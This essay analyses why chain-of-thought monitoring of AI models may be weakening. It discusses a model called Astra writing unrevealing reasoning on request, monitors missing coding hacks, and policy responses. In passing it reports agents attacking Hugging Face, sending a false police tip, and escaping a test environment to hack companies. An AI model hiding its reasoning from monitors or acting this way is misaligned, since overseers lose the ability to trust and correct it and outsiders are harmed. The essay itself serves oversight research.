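Better prediction probably reduces a model's need for written reasoning, because text often gives a result without the steps behind it. To predict the answer printed at the back of a textbook, a model has to do some of the calculation internally. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity (better prediction of text) consistently do more without written reasoning, and asks every leading company to publish the relationship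 for its own models. The correlation could partly reflect other improvements made at the same time. But if better prediction does reduce the need for written reasoning, developers would have to give up some progress in pretraining to avoid this, because prediction is one of the main things they try to improve.

#### Control over the text

Models have also quickly become better at controlling how they write their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. None of the frontier models at the time succeeded more than 15.4% of the time, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were failing but could not correct it. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

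In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a mug and floating dust, then gave the right answer. The text was easy to follow but contained nothing about how the model had found the answer. However, the question required only recall, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise its reasoning this way when a task required written reasoning.

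AISI's test results were similar. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly instructed the models to omit the content, and it gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models, and the cause is still uncertain. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture were not responsible. Controllability rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning, but this does not show whether either caused the other or something else caused both.

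#### Pachocki's three reasons

Two of the three reasons Pachocki gives for the decline match the measures in the November study: models control their reasoning better, and improved pretraining lets them do more without it. Neither measure would detect the third, the effect of supervising the messages that models now mix with their reasoning. A model might have little control over its reasoning and still write less revealing text because training had taught it to be careful in its messages.

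Fortune quotes Pachocki as expecting monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". This fits the November study, since better pretraining would affect monitoring even in a conventional network. But the study also found that some architectural changes add to the problem, so a developer could still make monitoring harder by choosing one of them.

Pachocki does not consider the decline irreversible. One proposal is to read the text and also monitor the network's internal activity directly. Such monitoring might help where a model writes nothing, though it would face a problem researchers found with BERT, where detecting information inside a network did not show how the network used it.

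### Whether the results conflict

The findings since December 2025 seem to disagree, but they concern different models and mostly measure different things.

| Evidence | Models | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Models from two large training runs | How well a monitor did during reinforcement learning | Early rise, then little change |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | How well a monitor did on each finished model | Lower for Astra, mainly because it wrote less |
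| OpenAI, November 2026 | Models with varied pretraining, architecture and later training | Ability without written reasoning, and control over the text | Both can rise as development advances |
| Taylor and colleagues, December 2026 | Frontier models before release | Several properties that support monitoring | Many weakening |
| Anwar and colleagues, October 2026 | Smaller models, up to 120 billion parameters | How well a monitor did after extra training | Improved |

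The December 2025 result is compatible with the later ones. It covered reinforcement learning in two earlier runs, whereas Astra also had better pretraining and at least some recurrent depth. Controllability can also rise during reinforcement learning while monitorability stays flat, because a model may be able to shape its reasoning but not do so unless asked. Across the studies, longer reasoning is more informative, and Astra's decline came largely from writing less.

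Anwar and colleagues provide the best evidence that developers can counteract the trend. Their method restored reasoning that had become brief or evasive, and improved the reasoning of a model that researchers had made less monitorable by training it on synthetic documents. It also helped models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. Monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

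These gains are not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, even with the same formula. In the coding test, the monitor's g-mean² rose from about 0.01 to 0.36. Without the limit on how far training could change the model's outputs, it reached 0.44, but the monitor then wrongly flagged a fifth of the honest solutions. Among a million jobs of which 1% were hacks, it would raise about 199,000 false alarms without the limit and 39,000 with it. The higher-scoring version would probably be less useful to a company whose agents were mostly honest.

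Scale is a more serious limitation. Nobody has published results for this training on a model like Astra, and the training affects a model's tendency to reason informatively more than its need to do so. A model that leaves out written steps will usually fail a task that requires them, but on other tasks the overseer depends on the training having worked, including in unusual situations it did not cover.

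The reward also favours text that predicts the output, even if it doesn't explain it. A model could reach a decision without writing out its reasoning, then state the decision before acting. A monitor could use that statement to stop a harmful action, but the statement would reveal little about why the model made the decision or what it might do next time.

### The comparison with parse trees

The history of written reasoning partly resembles that of parsers. As role-labelling networks learned more from raw text, they gained less from an external parse. Similarly, better pretraining has allowed Astra to solve problems internally that earlier models had to work through in writing. In both cases, a readable intermediate result became less necessary because the network had learned to do more itself.

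A parse gave a role labeller extra information, whereas written reasoning gives a model extra computation. Once networks could find the relevant structure on their own, developers could drop the parser and get better results. If they dropped written reasoning, today's models would lose the ability to solve many of the hardest problems they can now solve. End-to-end training has so far tended to lengthen their written reasoning on such problems, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

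Unlike a parse tree, a chain of thought also has no external standard to keep its meaning stable. Linguists defined what belonged in a parse tree, and engineers could compare a parser's output with the linguists' annotations. The vocabulary of a chain of thought can drift without making the text less useful to the model. The text can also remain pleasant to read after it stops reflecting the model's computation.

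Recurrent depth could make the comparison closer. It is another way to extend a chain of computation, and developers might come to prefer it if it gave better results than written reasoning at the same cost. Text would then lose much of its technical advantage, and whether models kept writing useful reasoning would depend more on developers deliberately choosing to preserve it.

Even if models still need to write out their reasoning on the hardest tasks, overseers may lose access to the reasoning that matters most. A model may need pages of reasoning to design a cyberattack but almost none to decide to flatter a patient or delete an inconvenient file. It could therefore write long, faithful solutions to difficult problems without writing anything about a harmful decision.

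## What could keep legible methods in use if they cost performance?

A legible method that reduces performance will stay in use only if someone values the record it produces enough to accept lower performance, or if a rule requires the method. At present, those who value the record that much are mainly the AI developers themselves. Existing rules mostly call for developers to report a loss of legibility but do not forbid it.

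### Who would pay for a readable step

A developer that runs thousands of agents inside its own company needs to know what they are doing, which gives it a reason to keep their reasoning in writing. Parse trees had no comparable use once translation worked without them. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that covered about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort, read whole sessions, including chains of thought, within 30 minutes of their end and passed only the problematic ones to people.

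How much extra a buyer should pay depends on the harm that reading prevents. In OpenAI's coding experiment, a monitor caught 95% of hacks when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could not. Suppose, with invented costs, that one job in 1,000 contains a hack and that each missed hack does $1,000 of damage. Reading the reasoning then saves

0.001 × (0.95 − 0.60) × $1,000 = $0.35 per job

If a job costs $2 to run, the company should accept a legible agent that costs up to 35 cents (17.5%) more, less the cost of the monitor. But if four fifths of the damage falls on other people, the company itself saves only 7 of those 35 cents. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on legibility whenever its agents can harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

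A developer may also have a safeguard and not switch it on. OpenAI has said its monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face agents if it had been running at the time (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

### Ought's two equilibria

Ought argued in 2022 that outcome-based and process-based systems are both "attractors", meaning that developers who have settled on one find it hard to leave.

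Developers are drawn towards outcomes because they can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system to improve it. If they start with meaningful parts and adjust them to raise an overall score, the parts drift away from their original roles, and soon nobody can interpret them separately. Something like this happened in MONA's loan experiment, where a stage meant to remove the applicant's nationality learned to pass it on.

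Ought's argument for a pressure toward legible methods is more speculative. It envisions an advanced system made of components with clear roles. One component proposes changing some weights to improve the overall results. Another rejects the proposal because the change would leave some component without a role that makes sense apart from the overall goal. Ought conceded that this protection is much narrower. It works only within a single system, and it assumes that people can distinguish fairly sharply between components that have a clear role and those that don't. It also does nothing to stop a competitor from building the end-to-end version.

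A commenter on the post doubted even the narrow version, because the reviewing component protects modularity only if the system's maintainers set it up to do so, and in any real deployment they would be under strong pressure to optimize for results. Ought's mechanism could keep a system modular if its maintainers wanted that, but it doesn't explain why they would keep resisting this pressure.

The same commenter suggested a better reason: reusable modules can be cheaper. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could join a general vision network to a general action network. Suppose the single network costs $10 million to train and $1 an hour to run. The two general networks cost $40 million to train and $1.50 an hour to run, but ten products share them, so each product's share of the training cost is $4 million. The modular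 arm is cheaper for the first 12 million hours of use. After that, the single network is cheaper because it costs less to run, which is why the commenter limited the argument to cases where training costs more than running.

This has partly come true, since most companies now build on a general model that someone else trained. But that shared module is an opaque network, and reuse requires only a common format, which people need not be able to read. The stages of the self-driving system UniAD, for example, exchange lists of learned numbers. Language models already use text, which helped keep the transcript in use in speech translation, but this advantage lasts only as long as text remains the most useful format.

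Another commenter argued that maintainers have a selfish reason to care about process, because a system optimized only for its results, with no insight into how it gets them, may fail in conditions unlike its training. Ought expected that people would probably switch to supervising the process for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble and someone had already worked out how to do it. Such trouble occurred in 2026, so what developers and governments have done since partly tests that expectation.

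### What developers have promised

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers create and publish evaluations of monitorability and that, "all else equal," they prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice. These recommendations are not binding, and the second does not apply when legibility reduces performance, because all else is then not equal. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but a researcher's name on a paper does not commit an employer. OpenAI's rule against supervising the chain of thought is more specific, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

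Davies and Bearman examined what these three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and chose one disclosure to track each condition, from 21 candidates.

| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model needs to reason in writing | Raw reasoning and details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the text | A legibility score on a standard scale |
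| The text matches the model's computation | Scores on a varied set of faithfulness tests |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it |
| Reading the reasoning adds something | The gap between monitors with and without access to it |

No company reported all five, but each was reported by at least one, so the full set seems feasible. The disclosures are voluntary and come mostly from private tests, which makes them hard for outsiders to repeat or compare. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep raw reasoning private, because competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

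Davies and Bearman expect disclosure to help with a coordination problem, since each company may hesitate to sacrifice performance for monitorability unless its rivals do the same. Whether it would help depends on what a company gains by abandoning legible reasoning while its rivals keep it. Suppose the result is worth 3 to each of two developers if both keep legible reasoning, 2 to each if both abandon it, and 1 to a developer that keeps it alone. If abandoning it alone is worth 2.5, each will keep it once assured that the other will, and disclosure can provide that assurance. If abandoning it alone is worth 4, each does better by abandoning it whatever the other does, so disclosure would document the decline but not prevent it.

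Astra is a discouraging case. OpenAI itself reported that the model was harder to monitor, and it drew much criticism, including pointed questions from Senator Chris Van Hollen to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act binds companies, including those that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but they may choose another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the same overview. That was about a month before OpenAI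 disclosed Astra's decline. OpenAI has said it will comply with the code, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

The code's safety chapter requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model they put on the market. The report must cover any material change in the risk landscape that affects how companies assess and reduce risk. One example is information about whether safeguards still work, "e.g. if the model’s chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". Constantin reads this as turning the 2025 paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office. The text is a little weaker than that, because it lists legibility as an example of relevant information and doesn't require every report to measure it.

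The wording also fits Astra badly. Astra's reasoning is mostly legible, but there is less of it, and it sometimes leaves out what determined the answer. A company could argue that nothing had become "less legible". It would probably lose, because the code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose and separately requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safeguards. A signatory that relies on reading the reasoning would find it hard to justify not disclosing a decline.

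Other provisions bear on the reasoning itself:

- Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and to those models' chains of thought, "if available". There is an exception for models similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe.
- Filtering out training data that might produce unfaithful reasoning, and making the reasoning more transparent, both appear as examples of safeguards. Neither is compulsory.
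- A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it no longer has good reason to think so, it must update its report.

The last of these may be the strongest. If a company's case for releasing a model depends on reading its reasoning, and the reasoning stops being informative, the company must find other evidence, add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can rest its case on something else, so the code protects legible reasoning only while the company's safety case depends on it.

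Outsiders may see little of this. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The legal case for scrutable systems

In the United States, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a third-party test environment and hacked several companies.

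Written reasoning is relevant to law because courts often need to establish what someone knew or intended. METR's investigators could answer such questions about the Hugging Face agents largely because the agents had written their reasons down. If an agent reasoned internally, a court would have to infer its purpose from its actions. This is an argument for a rule, but an article has no legal force.

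Existing American rules cover some of the same companies but do not protect the evidence. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. State laws also require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Complying with a duty to preserve logs would cost developers less than complying with a duty to build legible models, but it would not help if the logs contained no reasoning.

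### Pachocki's shared safety bars

Pachocki, who warned in September 2026 against a race into unmonitorability, wants more than reporting. In a passage quoted by The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), he wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but added that it could not solve the problem alone. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Pachocki's essay calls for international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety bars.

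None of this is binding yet. OpenAI decides what "as needed" means, and it has reasons to interpret the phrase loosely. On the day the essay appeared, the company also reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models and warning of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. That two rivals asked for restraint in the same month suggests each might accept a limit that also applied to the other.

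An enforced standard is the remedy for the harder version of the coordination problem, because it can make it unprofitable for one company to abandon legibility on its own. It would need an agreed test, and the choice of test could decide which models pass. For example, Astra compares much less favourably with its predecessor when both run at the same effort setting than when both write the same amount. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of evaluation open, partly to make their indicators harder to game. A formal standard can't be so flexible, because companies need to know in advance what they must pass, and a fixed test gives them something to train towards.

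### The May 2026 forecasts

Four months before Astra, the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The study draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, along with published research and the team's own analysis. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rates them for likelihood and severity. A "likely" problem has a 55–75% chance of reaching the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. A problem of the highest severity would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback.

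They considered chain of thought the most informative source at present, but under significant pressure. Models that recognise tests and behave differently in them already threaten some audits, and future systems might store memories as numbers instead of text. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight but isn't sufficient, and methods that examine a network's internal activity are not mature enough to make up the difference. Taylor personally judged current oversight "Not great, not terrible". Overall, they found that it is likely to erode "absent effective intervention".

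The ratings are the researchers' judgements, informed by the interviews, not a vote among the 25 experts. They help a developer decide which assumptions to check before relying on them. They are much less useful as predictions to be scored later, because nobody knows when AI research will be fully automated and a developer who heeds the warning may prevent the outcome.

Readers also can't simply combine these probabilities, because the result depends on whether the problems are independent. If three independent problems each had a 60% chance of damaging the same source of oversight, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three had a single cause, such as a change of architecture, the chance would still be 60%. Astra's decline fits the forecast's direction, but one event is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy. Even if the decline counted as a correct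 prediction, it would favour a forecast of 65% over one of 30% by only about two to one.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning, in which a model thinks entirely in its internal state, will take over. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that if it does, one of the strongest sources of oversight disappears. Davies and Bearman give a reason to expect this change, which is that removing the need to reason in words could make models significantly more efficient and capable. They also report that no developer has confirmed using such a design in a frontier model. The change might be gradual, because there are many designs between a model that must write its reasoning down and one that never needs to. If a company's models eventually stopped producing chains of thought, the EU code's guarantee of access to them would not require the company to show evaluators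 anything, because it applies only "if available".
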